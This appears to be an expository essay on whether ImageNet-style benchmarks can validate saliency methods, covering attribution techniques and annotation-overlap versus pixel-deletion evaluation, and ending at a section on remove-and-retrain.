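# Can natural-image benchmarks with many classes validate saliency methods?

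## What a saliency map claims and what it takes to check it

A saliency method scores each pixel or region of an image by its importance to the output of an image classifier, a program that assigns images to classes such as "gazelle" or "fireboat". The scores for one image and one class make up a saliency map, which researchers usually display as a heatmap over the photograph. Much of the literature calls these methods feature attribution methods. Engineers use them to trace a classifier's mistakes, or to check that a classifier's good test results depend on features that will also be present in new images.

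Dozens of these methods exist, and they often disagree. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean that the methods ranked the features in the same order of importance. Anyone who wants to use a saliency map therefore needs a way to test the methods. Researchers often run these tests on large photograph collections with many classes, especially ImageNet, although nobody knows for certain which features a classifier uses to tell those classes apart.

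### From pixels to class scores

A colour photograph enters a classifier as a list of numbers, three for each pixel. Most image classifiers are neural networks, which pass the list through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear function. Researchers train the network by adjusting the weights until the outputs match the labels on a large set of example images. The last layer produces one number for each class, called the class score or logit, which can be any real number. The classifier predicts the class with the highest logit.

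A further step, the softmax function, converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. If $S_c$ is the logit of class $c$, its probability is

$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}$$

where the sum runs over all the classes. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, give an example: for a photograph that shows an acoustic guitar, Google's Inception network assigned 0.32 to "electric guitar", 0.24 to "acoustic guitar" and 0.21 to "Labrador". The formula makes the ratio of two probabilities depend only on the difference between their logits, so "electric guitar" led "acoustic guitar" by the natural logarithm of 0.32/0.24, or about 0.29.

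It matters whether a saliency map explains a class's logit or its probability. If a patch of the image raises every logit by the same amount, the probabilities don't change, so the patch is important to the logit but irrelevant to the probability. The probability of a class can also rise only because the scores of other classes fall. For that reason, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, preferred logits when they generated images typical of a class, and they used logits for their saliency maps too. Most later work on saliency does the same, though Ribeiro and colleagues explain the probability.

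In *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) define an attribution method as a function that takes a model, an image and a class and returns one number for each value in the image. Changing any of the three inputs can change the correct map. In a photograph of a monkey and a spoon, the map for "monkey" should differ from the map for "spoon", and two networks that both classify the photograph as "monkey" may rely on different pixels. A saliency map is therefore a claim about a particular network, and looking at the photograph alone cannot confirm it.

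### How the common methods work

The simplest method uses the gradient. Simonyan and colleagues compute the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel value and take its size as the pixel's importance. The derivative measures how the score responds to a tiny change in the pixel value, and larger changes can have a different effect. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, even though the output depends only on $x$.

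Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose instead, begins with a baseline image $x'$, usually a black one, and moves in a straight line to the real image $x$. It averages the gradient along the way and multiplies the average for each pixel by the distance that the pixel value has travelled:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

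The resulting scores sum to the model's output on the image minus its output on the baseline. In the one-variable example, with a baseline of 0, $x$ receives the full difference of 1.

SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of an image, computes a gradient map for each copy and averages the maps. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) designed it because raw gradient maps of photographs tend to look like scattered bright dots. They acknowledged that the dots might accurately show what the network uses, but gave evidence for another explanation, that the gradient fluctuates sharply between images that people cannot tell apart. They said they had no ground truth, so they compared the maps by eye.

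Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) works on a late layer of the network, where a coarse grid, 14 by 14 cells in some networks, still preserves the layout of the image. It weights each feature on that grid by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that feature, adds up the weighted features and sets negative totals to zero. The heatmap is blurry, but it separates a cat from a dog in the same picture far better than several methods that produce sharper maps.

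Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) distributes the classifier's output score backward through the network, one layer at a time. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) gives a basic rule that divides each unit's score among the units that fed it, in proportion to their contributions, so that the total stays the same down to the pixels. Positive scores count as evidence for the class and negative scores as evidence against it.

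LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, uses only the network's inputs and outputs. It cuts the image into patches of similar pixels, greys out random selections of them, and records the class probability each time. It then fits a linear formula to the results, giving more weight to the versions closest to the original. A patch's importance is its coefficient in the formula.

All six procedures compute something well defined, but they need not compute the same thing. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with a model that multiplies two inputs, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, at the point (1, 1). Integrated Gradients with the baseline (0, 0) gives each input half the credit. With the baseline (1, 0) it gives all the credit to $x_2$, because only $x_2$ has changed. Neither result is an error. The choice of baseline has a more awkward effect on photographs. A pixel with the same value as the baseline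 always scores zero, so with a black baseline, a black ball on a white background gets no importance even if the network recognises the ball.

Before we can test whether a saliency map is right, we have to define what makes a feature "important." Here, a feature is important if a particular model relies on it, meaning that the model's output depends on it. We show this by changing the feature and seeing whether the output changes. A map is faithful if it agrees with what the model relies on.

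### ImageNet and the features of a class

ImageNet is a database of labelled photographs that Jia Deng and colleagues introduced in 2009. Simonyan and colleagues used the version from a yearly image-recognition competition, which has 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes. Each label applies to a whole photograph, so the label "gazelle" doesn't specify whether a network should rely on the horns, the coat, the outline or the dry grass. Training rewards any combination of pixels that produces the right label, and with 1,000 classes averaging over a thousand photographs each, there can be a great many such combinations. Some ImageNet photographs also come with boxes that people have drawn around the object, for a separate competition in locating objects. These boxes mark only where the object is, so they don't show how a network recognises it.

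The question "which features define this class?" has at least three answers. Asked about wolves, people would probably name the muzzle, the ears and the build. A second answer is whatever separates the wolf photographs from the rest of the collection, and a third is the features on which the model's output depends. Gevaert and colleagues distinguish the second from the third, because a model can often predict well from only some of the informative features, and a model that has memorised chance patterns in its training set can use features of no general value.

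Ribeiro and colleagues built a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the background, where a person would look at the animal. They trained it on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose. This evidence comes from the classifier's predictions and doesn't depend on any saliency map. They then showed ten predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Twelve of the students mentioned snow as a possible feature before seeing LIME's maps, and 25 did afterwards.

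Selvaraju and colleagues studied a less artificial case. They trained a network to distinguish doctors from nurses on the top 250 image search results for each class. Men appeared in 78% of the doctor pictures and women in 93% of the nurse pictures. Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. The maps alone would be weak evidence, since the reliability of such maps is in dispute, but the network's errors were consistent with them. It mistook several female doctors for nurses and male nurses for doctors. After the team added female doctors and male nurses to the training set, accuracy on new images rose from 82% to 90%, though the 90% was measured on a more balanced test set.

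In both cases the surprising map was the useful one. This is a problem for any test that scores maps higher when they match what people expect.

### The baseball bat

Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, illustrate the difficulty with a hypothetical network that has learned to detect baseball bats. The network might use the bat itself, as one would expect. But bats tend to appear in photographs with a hitter and a glove, so it could also achieve high accuracy by answering "bat" whenever it finds those two. It might even use the glove when a hitter is present and the bat otherwise, in which case the correct map would vary from one photograph to the next. Kim and colleagues then build artificial images in which they can settle such questions.

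Now suppose that a tester scores saliency maps against an outline of the bat. Taking only the two simplest networks and two possible maps, there are four outcomes:

| The network relies on | The map marks | Score against the outline | Faithful map? |
|---|---|---|---|
| the bat | the bat | high | yes |
| the bat | the hitter and the glove | low | no |
| the hitter and the glove | the hitter and the glove | low | yes |
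| the hitter and the glove | the bat | high | no |

A low score may mean that the saliency method has failed, that the method has worked but the network uses features nobody expected, or that the annotator's outline is wrong. For example, if the annotator traced the bat in the hitter's hands but missed one leaning against the fence, a map that marks both will lose points, even though both are bats and the network uses both. The score alone does not distinguish these cases. High scores are no more reliable, as the last row shows. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) makes the same complaint about a heatmap that highlights a cat's ears and persuades people that the network recognises cats by their ears, because a person might do so.

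The outline measures localization, the agreement between a map and a region that people have marked. Selvaraju and colleagues distinguished this from faithfulness, a visualization's "ability to accurately explain the function learned by the model", and tested for each separately. Their 2016 figures for two older methods, CAM and c-MWP, suggest that the distinction matters in practice. CAM was much better at placing boxes around ImageNet objects, with an error rate of 57.2% against 70.9%. When the team instead covered patches of an image and checked whether the class score changed most where the map was brightest, c-MWP did slightly better, with a rank correlation of 0.220 against 0.208. The order of the two methods reversed, although the second gap is too small to rely on, especially as that test used a different set of photographs and CAM requires a modified network. According to Sarpong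 and Commey, evaluations on the same benchmarks still reach incompatible conclusions about which method is the most faithful.

Sundararajan and colleagues gave up on empirical tests because every test they could think of failed to separate faults in the model, faults in the saliency method, and side effects of altering the image. They turned instead to axioms, properties that any acceptable method should have, and argued that Integrated Gradients is the only method of its kind to satisfy a certain set of them. Other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report these counterexamples and supply repaired versions of the claims in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*. Even a sound uniqueness proof would leave the choice of baseline open, and the saliency map can depend heavily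 on that choice, as the black ball example shows.

An empirical test is reliable when the correct answer is known independently of the map. In one experiment with text, Ribeiro and colleagues trained simple classifiers of book and DVD reviews that could use at most ten words for any one review. They read those words directly from the classifier and found that LIME recovered more than 90% of them on average. No one can directly read which features a network trained on ImageNet uses.

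There are four views on whether a benchmark of natural photographs in many classes can validate a saliency method. The first is that it can, because an accurate classifier must mostly use the object, so the region people mark is a good enough reference. The second is that human marks are unnecessary, because one can remove the pixels a map ranks highest and measure how far the class score falls. Kim and colleagues hold the stricter view that a test needs synthetic images whose maker decides which features determine the label and then verifies that the network has learned to use them. The fourth is that photographs can serve if the experimenter inserts a feature into them and controls its connection with the label, so that at least one part of the correct answer is known.

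## The case for scoring maps against annotated objects

On the first view, saliency methods should be tested on photographs with clutter, bad lighting and half-hidden objects, because engineers want to explain networks that classify such photographs. A method that works on coloured squares may fail on a street scene. People have already drawn boxes or outlines around objects in many photographs, mostly for research on object detection, and reusing these annotations takes almost no extra work. A network that recognises gazelles in thousands of new photographs most likely responds to the gazelles, so the outline of the gazelle should be a reasonable reference for the saliency map.

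The annotations don't have to be a correct reference for every image. Researchers usually want to know which of two methods is better, and they can test both on the same network, photographs and annotations. If an annotator has drawn a box too wide, or the network uses the background in one picture, both methods score lower. Over thousands of images, the better method should still score higher.

The photographs' realism is an advantage. The rest of the case depends on how researchers compute the scores, what the annotators marked, and what the networks use.

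### Three overlap scores

The pointing game looks only at the brightest pixel of each map. Let $E_i(p)$ be the saliency of pixel $p$ in image $i$, and $A_i$ the annotation mask, the set of pixels that people have marked. Over $N$ images,

$$\mathrm{PG} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\arg\max_p E_i(p)\in A_i\right]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the brightest pixel lies inside the mask and 0 otherwise.

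Intersection over union (IoU) takes the shape of the map into account. The tester picks a threshold, calls the set of pixels above it $B_i$, and divides the area that $B_i$ and the mask share by the area that they cover together:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_i = \frac{|B_i\cap A_i|}{|B_i\cup A_i|}$$

Relevance mass accuracy (RMA) needs no threshold. For a map without negative scores, it is the share of the total saliency that falls inside the mask:

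$$\mathrm{RMA}_i = \frac{\sum_{p\in A_i}E_i(p)}{\sum_p E_i(p)}$$

In a photograph of 10,000 pixels where a dog fills 2,000, a map that is equally bright everywhere contains no information but has an IoU and an RMA of 0.2, and a pixel chosen at random lands on the dog one time in five. The score of a useless map is therefore the share of the picture that the object fills, which makes scores hard to compare between datasets with large objects and datasets with small ones. A map with a single bright spot of 100 pixels on the dog's head has a perfect pointing game score and a perfect RMA, but an IoU of only 0.05, even if the network uses only the head.

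These differences can reverse a ranking. In *PhaseWin Search Framework Enable Efficient Object-Level Interpretation*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested methods for explaining object detectors, which are networks that draw a box around each object they name. On the COCO photograph collection, one version of their method, PhaseWin, put its brightest point on the target in 98.9% of cases, against 54.3% for the older method ODAM. But ODAM put a slightly larger share of its saliency on the target, 20.3% against 18.4%. Gu and colleagues list both measures as location metrics and test faithfulness separately.

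### What the annotators marked

*Saliency-Bench* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) is the most systematic attempt at this kind of test. It brings together eight annotated datasets from existing sources, none of them ImageNet, with about 56,000 images in total. Five of the datasets have only two classes: man or woman, natural or urban scene, lung nodule or none, pancreatic tumour or none, and security X-rays with or without a prohibited item. For these five, people marked the relevant regions. The other three have more classes: 20 kinds of object, 37 breeds of cat and dog, and 127 human actions. Their masks separate the foreground from the background, and Zhang and colleagues treat them as proxies for human explanations.

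Annotations exist at scale, but the plentiful ones only mark where the object is. Zhang and colleagues defend the pet masks by arguing that someone explaining the label "cat" or "dog" would point to the animal. However, the dataset has 37 breeds. The masks for a Siamese and a Birman both outline the whole cat, although something inside the outline must distinguish the two breeds.

Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations*, tried to get a finer reference by asking people. For each of 1,000 photographs from PASCAL VOC and 100 from ImageNet, they had ten people circle the areas that best explained the object. They overlaid the ten selections to make a mask in which each pixel's value reflects how many people chose it. In pictures of living things, people tended to choose the face.

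The team tested these masks on Grad-CAM maps for 100 pictures of cats and dogs. They gave each map two scores, one for its pixel-by-pixel agreement with the attention mask and one for its agreement with a plain outline of the animal. The two scores correlated at 0.896. Mohseni and colleagues also found a statistically significant difference between them, but they tested whether the scores were numerically equal, which provides little evidence about which is better. When 200 other people rated the maps from 1 to 10, their ratings correlated more strongly with the attention score (0.428) than with the outline score (0.268).

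The ratings were also biased. People were more critical of maps that missed part of the animal than of maps that spilled onto the background, and nobody rated any map below 3, even where both masks gave it a very low score. More importantly, even a benchmark that predicts these ratings better still only models human opinion. Mohseni and colleagues say that their benchmark does not measure fidelity to the network, and they assume that the maps are faithful. They also trimmed every selection to the exact outline of the object to correct for shaky drawing, so the finished mask would have left out the snow behind a wolf even if all ten people had circled it.

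### How well overlap agrees with tests of faithfulness

If accurate networks mostly use the object, then methods with high overlap should also do well on tests of faithfulness. Zhang and colleagues ran both kinds of test on six methods, using two older networks, ResNet-18 and VGG-19. Four of the methods are Grad-CAM, its variant Grad-CAM++, Integrated Gradients, and input × gradient, which multiplies each pixel value by its gradient. The other two hide parts of the image. Occlusion slides a patch across it and records how far the class score falls, and RISE averages the results of many random masks. They tested faithfulness with insertion, which starts from a blank image, adds the pixels in order of saliency, and averages the class probability along the way, so a higher score is better.

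The results give the first view some support. With ResNet-18, the same method had both the best IoU and the best insertion score on six of the eight datasets (RISE on four, occlusion on two). But the margins were often tiny, and both methods hide parts of the image, much as the insertion test does.

On the man-or-woman dataset, the scores came apart:

| Method (ResNet-18) | Mean IoU | Pointing game | Insertion |
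|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.344 | 0.214 | 0.363 |
| RISE | 0.342 | 0.331 | 0.845 |
| Input × gradient | 0.340 | 0.291 | 0.401 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.142 | 0.291 | 0.663 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.130 | 0.308 | 0.688 |
| Occlusion | 0.130 | 0.262 | 0.679 |

Integrated Gradients ranks first by IoU and last by both other measures. On the 20 PASCAL VOC objects, with the same network design, it ranks fourth by IoU and first by the other two. Zhang and colleagues also report how closely each method's overlap scores correlate with insertion. The correlations range from 0.24 to 0.93, depending on the method, the network and the overlap score, so a method's overlap score alone doesn't show how strong the correlation is.

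The choice of dataset also affects IoU far more than the choice of method. With ResNet-18, the mean IoU was between 0.06 and 0.12 for pancreatic tumours and between 0.50 and 0.54 for PASCAL VOC objects. Even a useless map has a higher IoU on a large object, such as a sofa, than on a small one, such as a tumour.

Scores are even harder to interpret when the network changes. Zhang and colleagues also scored the attention maps of a vision transformer, a newer kind of network that weighs relations between patches of the image. On the pets, these maps had an IoU of 0.306, compared with 0.186 for the best method on ResNet-18. The researchers call attention a promising alternative to the older methods. But the comparison changes both the network and the method, so the maps may score higher only because the transformer uses more of the animal.

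### What recent papers conclude from overlap

Researchers still rely on masks of this kind. In *Learn to Rank*, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to draw saliency maps for an ImageNet classifier. They rewarded it for good results on insertion and on deletion, the reverse test, in which the most salient pixels are removed first and the class probability should fall quickly. Since the network could have learned to exploit quirks of the two tests, they also compared its maps with outlines of ImageNet objects. Their method had an IoU of 0.667, behind the much slower MDA at 0.702 but ahead of TIS at 0.586 and ViT-CX at 0.535. They conclude that their maps reflect where the objects are and are not an artifact of the training objective.

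The result does make it unlikely that the maps are noise. It is weaker evidence that they show what the classifier uses, because the map-drawing network is built on DINOv3, a separate and larger vision network, and the crisp outlines may come from there. One of the team's own experiments shows that a map can highlight the expected features when the classifier is using something else. The team retrained the classifier with a white circle in every training picture of sunglasses, and it then correctly classified every test picture of sunglasses that had the circle. The map-drawing network, trained on the original classifier, at first highlighted the usual features of sunglasses. It highlighted the circle only after the team had adjusted it to the retrained classifier.

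The order of the methods changes here too. Schinagl and colleagues subtracted the deletion score from the insertion score for the same classifier on a larger set of ImageNet photographs. TIS ranked first of the four methods with 0.439, and MDA ranked third with 0.397.

Kibria and Lafond (2026), in *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification*, use masks to evaluate networks rather than saliency maps. They trained two copies of a vision transformer on CUB-200, which has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. One copy learned from species labels and the other from written descriptions of the birds, and then both were trained to name the species. The share of saliency on the background (1 minus the RMA) was lower for the copy that had learned from descriptions, and they conclude that this copy relies less on the background. They found a similar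 trend with photographs of pets.

That conclusion holds only if the saliency maps are faithful. The study included perturbation tests, but these hid the most or least salient patches wherever they were in the image. A direct test would be to replace the background behind the birds and check whether the predictions change.

### When errors don't average out

Some errors in the reference annotations cancel out when methods are compared. A box that is too wide affects every method in much the same way, and random errors in individual annotations average out over enough images. Errors that favour one method over another still bias the comparison.

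Suppose the pixel that matters most to the network lies on the object in a share $q$ of the images and on the background in the rest. A perfectly faithful method then has a pointing game score of $q$, while a program that finds the main object in any photograph without using the network scores close to 1. If $q$ is 0.8, the faithful method scores about 0.2 lower, and adding more images makes this wrong ranking more certain without changing the gap.

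Real saliency methods are less extreme than this, but they may differ in how strongly they favour objects, edges or the centre of the picture. Comparing them on the same images doesn't remove these differences. No one knows $q$ for ImageNet either, where backgrounds also contain clues to the label. We can't infer it from high accuracy, because a background clue present in both the training and test photographs also raises accuracy.

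### Whether overlap measures what users need

A defender of this scoring method can argue for it without appealing to faithfulness. Perhaps maps that closely match the object are the most useful to the people who read them, whatever the network does. Experiments with people can test this claim.

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, showed 320 online participants photographs, each with the label and confidence score that the network ResNet-34 had given it, and asked them whether the label was correct. About half the participants saw images from ImageNet and half from Stanford Dogs, a set of 120 breeds within ImageNet. One group saw nothing more. Others also saw a map from Grad-CAM or from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for a small set of pixels that keeps the class score as high as possible. Another group saw the output of a program that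 highlights the main object and ignores the classifier, like the one in the argument above. The last group saw the three most similar training images from the predicted class. A third of the test images contained tiny alterations that the researchers had made, which caused the network to err.

| Extra help | Correct decisions, ImageNet | Correct decisions, Stanford Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
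| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Main object, ignoring the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, the differences between the three kinds of heatmap were not statistically significant. On the dogs, users of Extremal Perturbation did significantly worse than people with no extra help. Results for heatmaps are better if one leaves out the altered images and weights the rest by how often such cases occur in ImageNet. Teams with a heatmap then reached up to 88.8%, compared with 84.8% with confidence alone and 80.8% for the network without a human. But the program that ignores the classifier also beat the network on its own, so at least some of this benefit doesn't require a map of what the network uses.

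Nguyen and colleagues then checked whether maps with better overlap led to better decisions. They took 150 correctly classified photographs from each dataset and compared the participants' accuracy with the pointing game, IoU, and a score that counts a map as correct if a box around its bright region overlaps the annotator's box with an IoU above 0.5. The correlations were between 0.15 and 0.22 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet and between −0.12 and 0.07 in every other case. These figures probably understate the true relationship, because as few as two people saw some pairs of image and map, which makes the accuracy measure noisy. The researchers also noticed that the heatmaps often highlighted the main object whether or not the network was right. This may explain the weak correlations, since such a map gives the user no sign of an error.

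A year later, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, asked whether maps teach people how a network behaves. Their 1,150 participants studied pictures together with the network's answers, in three rounds of five. After each round they had to predict the network's answers for seven new pictures, this time without maps. The researchers defined the usefulness of a method after $K$ examples as

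$$U_K = \frac{P\left(\psi^{(K)}(x)=f(x)\right)}{P\left(\psi^{(0)}(x)=f(x)\right)}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the network's answer, $\psi^{(K)}(x)$ is the prediction of a person who studied the examples with maps, and $\psi^{(0)}(x)$ is the prediction of someone who studied them without maps. A value above 1 means the maps helped. The overall score combines the three rounds.

The first task used a wolf-or-husky network that relied on the background, modelled on Ribeiro and colleagues' network. Grad-CAM had the highest overall score, 1.34. After the second round, Grad-CAM users predicted the network correctly 85.7% of the time, against 66.2% for people without maps. An outline of the animal would have been a poor reference, because a useful map had to highlight the snow and grass, and all three overlap scores penalize those pixels.

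In the second task, telling two families of leaves apart, the six methods scored between 1.05 and 1.13. In the third, people had to predict how an ImageNet network would classify kit foxes and red foxes, which it often confused. The scores ranged from 0.90 to 1.00, so no method helped. Colin and colleagues suggest that a map shows which parts of an image affect the network's answer, but not which properties of those parts matter. If two foxes' ears are equally bright on their maps, the viewer still won't know which property of the ears decided the answer. The experiment used only one pair of ImageNet classes, so it can't show how common this problem is.

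The study, which did not test overlap scores directly, found that deletion, a test of faithfulness, did not predict how useful the maps were to people. Usefulness is therefore a third property, alongside overlap and faithfulness, and a benchmark has to measure it to support claims about it.

### Better overlap on brain scans

Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, examined a case in which overlap clearly improved. They used 3,064 brain scans from 233 patients with three types of tumour, and radiologists had outlined the tumours. They trained one ResNet-50 in the usual way and another with the added goal that flipping or cropping a scan should change its Grad-CAM map in the same way. The training did not use the outlines.

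The additional goal raised the pointing game score from 27.2% to 36.0% and RMA from 11.2% to 18.0%. The faithfulness tests gave mixed results. Insertion improved from 0.73 to 0.78, while deletion, where lower is better, worsened from 0.36 to 0.41. A third test, which removes whole regions in order of their saliency, gave 0.57 for both networks. The changes in insertion and deletion are no larger than the typical variation between the five patient groups on which the team repeated the experiment, so they are weak evidence of any change. The team used one dataset, one network design, one saliency method and one random seed, and the result doesn't show how often this happens with ImageNet photographs.

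The scans also give reason to doubt that an accurate network must use the object. Earlier researchers had shown that one can predict the type of tumour in this dataset from parts of the image outside the tumour. The ordinary network in Akter and colleagues' experiment classified 94.9% of the pituitary tumours correctly, but the brightest point of its map lay inside the tumour in only 7.1% of cases. Either the network recognised these tumours largely from the rest of the scan, or Grad-CAM highlighted the wrong part of the scan.

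## The case for measuring what happens when pixels are removed

The tumour outlines couldn't show whether the network used the parts of the brain scans that Grad-CAM highlighted. A more direct check is to blank out those parts and run the network again. If the score for "pituitary tumour" falls sharply, the network was probably using those pixels, whether or not they lie on the tumour.

On the second view, this check is all a benchmark needs. Its defenders accept that nobody knows which features define a gazelle, but they only want to test whether the map agrees with the network, and they can run the network as often as they like. No one has to mark any images, so a benchmark with a thousand classes takes no more work than one with two.

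### Deletion and insertion

In the usual test, deletion, the tester sorts the pixels of an image from most to least salient, replaces the first few with a neutral fill, such as grey, and records the probability that the network then gives the class. The tester repeats this with the next few pixels until the whole image is blank, then averages the recorded probabilities. If the map has the order right, the probability collapses early and the average is low. Insertion restores the pixels to a blank image in the same order, so a high average is better.

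Let $x$ be an image of $N$ pixels, $x'$ the blank image, and $f_c$ the probability of class $c$. Let $M_k$ be a mask that is 1 for the $k$ most salient pixels and 0 elsewhere. Schinagl and colleagues, who trained their map-drawing network on these two scores, define them as

$$\mathrm{Del} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} f_c\big((1-M_k)\odot x + M_k\odot x'\big)$$

$$\mathrm{Ins} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} f_c\big(M_k\odot x + (1-M_k)\odot x'\big)$$

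where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. In practice testers replace pixels in batches, because a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels would otherwise need 50,176 runs. Both scores depend only on the order of the pixels, so a map with the right order and badly wrong proportions loses nothing.

For example, suppose a network gives a photograph a probability of 0.9 for "gazelle" and gives an all-grey image 0.1. We divide the photograph into four regions. The grass adds 0.5 to the probability, the animal's head 0.2, and its body 0.1, while the sky adds nothing. One saliency map ranks the regions grass, head, body, sky, and another ranks them head, body, grass, sky.

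| Regions changed | Deletion, grass first | Deletion, head first | Insertion, grass first | Insertion, head first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Average | 0.20 | 0.375 | 0.80 | 0.625 |

The map that starts with the grass does better on both scores, although the other map would do better if compared with an outline of the gazelle. The example assumes that the effects of the regions add up. In a real network they may not. If the head and the grass are each sufficient alone, deleting only one of them may change nothing.

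Some testers delete the least salient pixels first, so the probability should stay high for as long as possible. As Gevaert and colleagues point out, restoring the most salient pixels to a blank image is the same as deleting all the others, so this variant runs the network on the same images as insertion. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) uses this variant, replacing up to 90% of the pixels with the average colour. *DAVE* (2026), which proposes a saliency method for vision transformers, also relies on pixel deletion, without changing the network's weights.

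### Images unlike any in the training set

A photograph with nine tenths of its pixels greyed out looks unlike any image in ImageNet, so the classifier's score may fall because the image is strange rather than because the missing pixels mattered.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs degraded in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information about the class was therefore still in the pictures, but the original network couldn't use it.

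Comparing saliency methods on the same network with the same number of pixels removed doesn't ensure that the strangeness of the altered images affects them all equally, because it also depends on which pixels are removed. A thousand scattered grey dots create far more new edges than one grey block of the same area. Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023), in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*, applied 14 tests to nine saliency methods. They warn that methods with sparse, speckled maps, such as gradient-based ones, will usually score best on tests of faithfulness, and suggest using these tests only to compare methods whose maps look alike.

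A simple precaution is to stop removing pixels early. Gevaert and colleagues remove at most 15% of them, as the inventors of the deletion test did. *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer* (2025) instead uses insertion as the main score, on the grounds that deletion produces unfamiliar images. This doesn't solve the problem, because insertion begins with images that are almost entirely blank.

### What to put in the gap

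A tester can't remove a pixel from an image without putting something else there. Common replacements are black, the average colour, random noise and a blurred copy of the photograph, and the choice can change which saliency method scores best.

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, tested four saliency methods on a small network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. They deleted the most salient pixels first. Input × gradient ranked highest when they replaced the deleted pixels with the average colour, but SHAP, which divides credit among pixels by a rule from game theory, ranked highest when they used random colours.

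The order of removal mattered even more. When the team deleted the least salient pixels first, the ranking reversed. An edge detector, which marks sharp changes of colour without using the network, was now among the best scorers. Tomsett and colleagues suggest this is because an edge detector gives its lowest scores to large areas of plain colour, and painting those areas in the average colour destroys little information. Painting along an edge also doesn't remove it, since a line of a different contrast remains.

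These results make a single deletion score hard to trust, but they don't show that one fill is right and the others wrong, because each fill tests a different change. A network may give "gazelle" a much lower score when black replaces the grass, but almost as high a score as before when a green blur replaces it. Both results are valid, and together they suggest that the network uses the colour of the grass more than the blades. A tester would be wrong to report either result as the effect of removing the grass in general.

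### Averages and single images

Most people who look at a saliency map want to know about one photograph. Tomsett and colleagues therefore checked whether different images lead to the same ranking of methods. They used Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that psychologists use to check whether several raters agree:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here each image acts as a rater, $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the images' rankings, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means that every image gives the same ranking, and 0 means that the rankings agree no better than chance. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable.

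The highest alpha in the study was 0.48, for replacing the 100 most salient pixels with the average colour. It was this high partly because the edge detector did consistently badly on that test. Without the edge detector, alpha was 0.37, and with random colours it was only 0.13.

The averages over all 10,000 test images were nevertheless very precise. A test can show that one method does better on average and still be a poor guide to which method produced the better map for a particular image. Tomsett and colleagues used one network and one dataset, and they present their findings as proof that such tests can be unreliable, not that they always are.

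Unfamiliar images may be part of the cause. Gomez and Mouchère (2023), in *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification*, trained ResNet-50 networks on both ordinary and masked images, using masks like those in the tests. They used images of birds, cars, aircraft, bowels and human embryos, and found that such changes to the training could significantly raise alpha. The size of the gain depended on the test, the dataset and the saliency methods.

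### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues proposed a more radical solution called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They compute a saliency map for every training and test image, replace the most salient 10% of each image with the average colour, and train five new networks from scratch on the modified training images. They repeat this for 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. Since the new networks have learned from images with replaced pixels, their accuracy should no longer fall just because such images are unfamiliar. The best saliency method is the one whose deletions reduce accuracy most.

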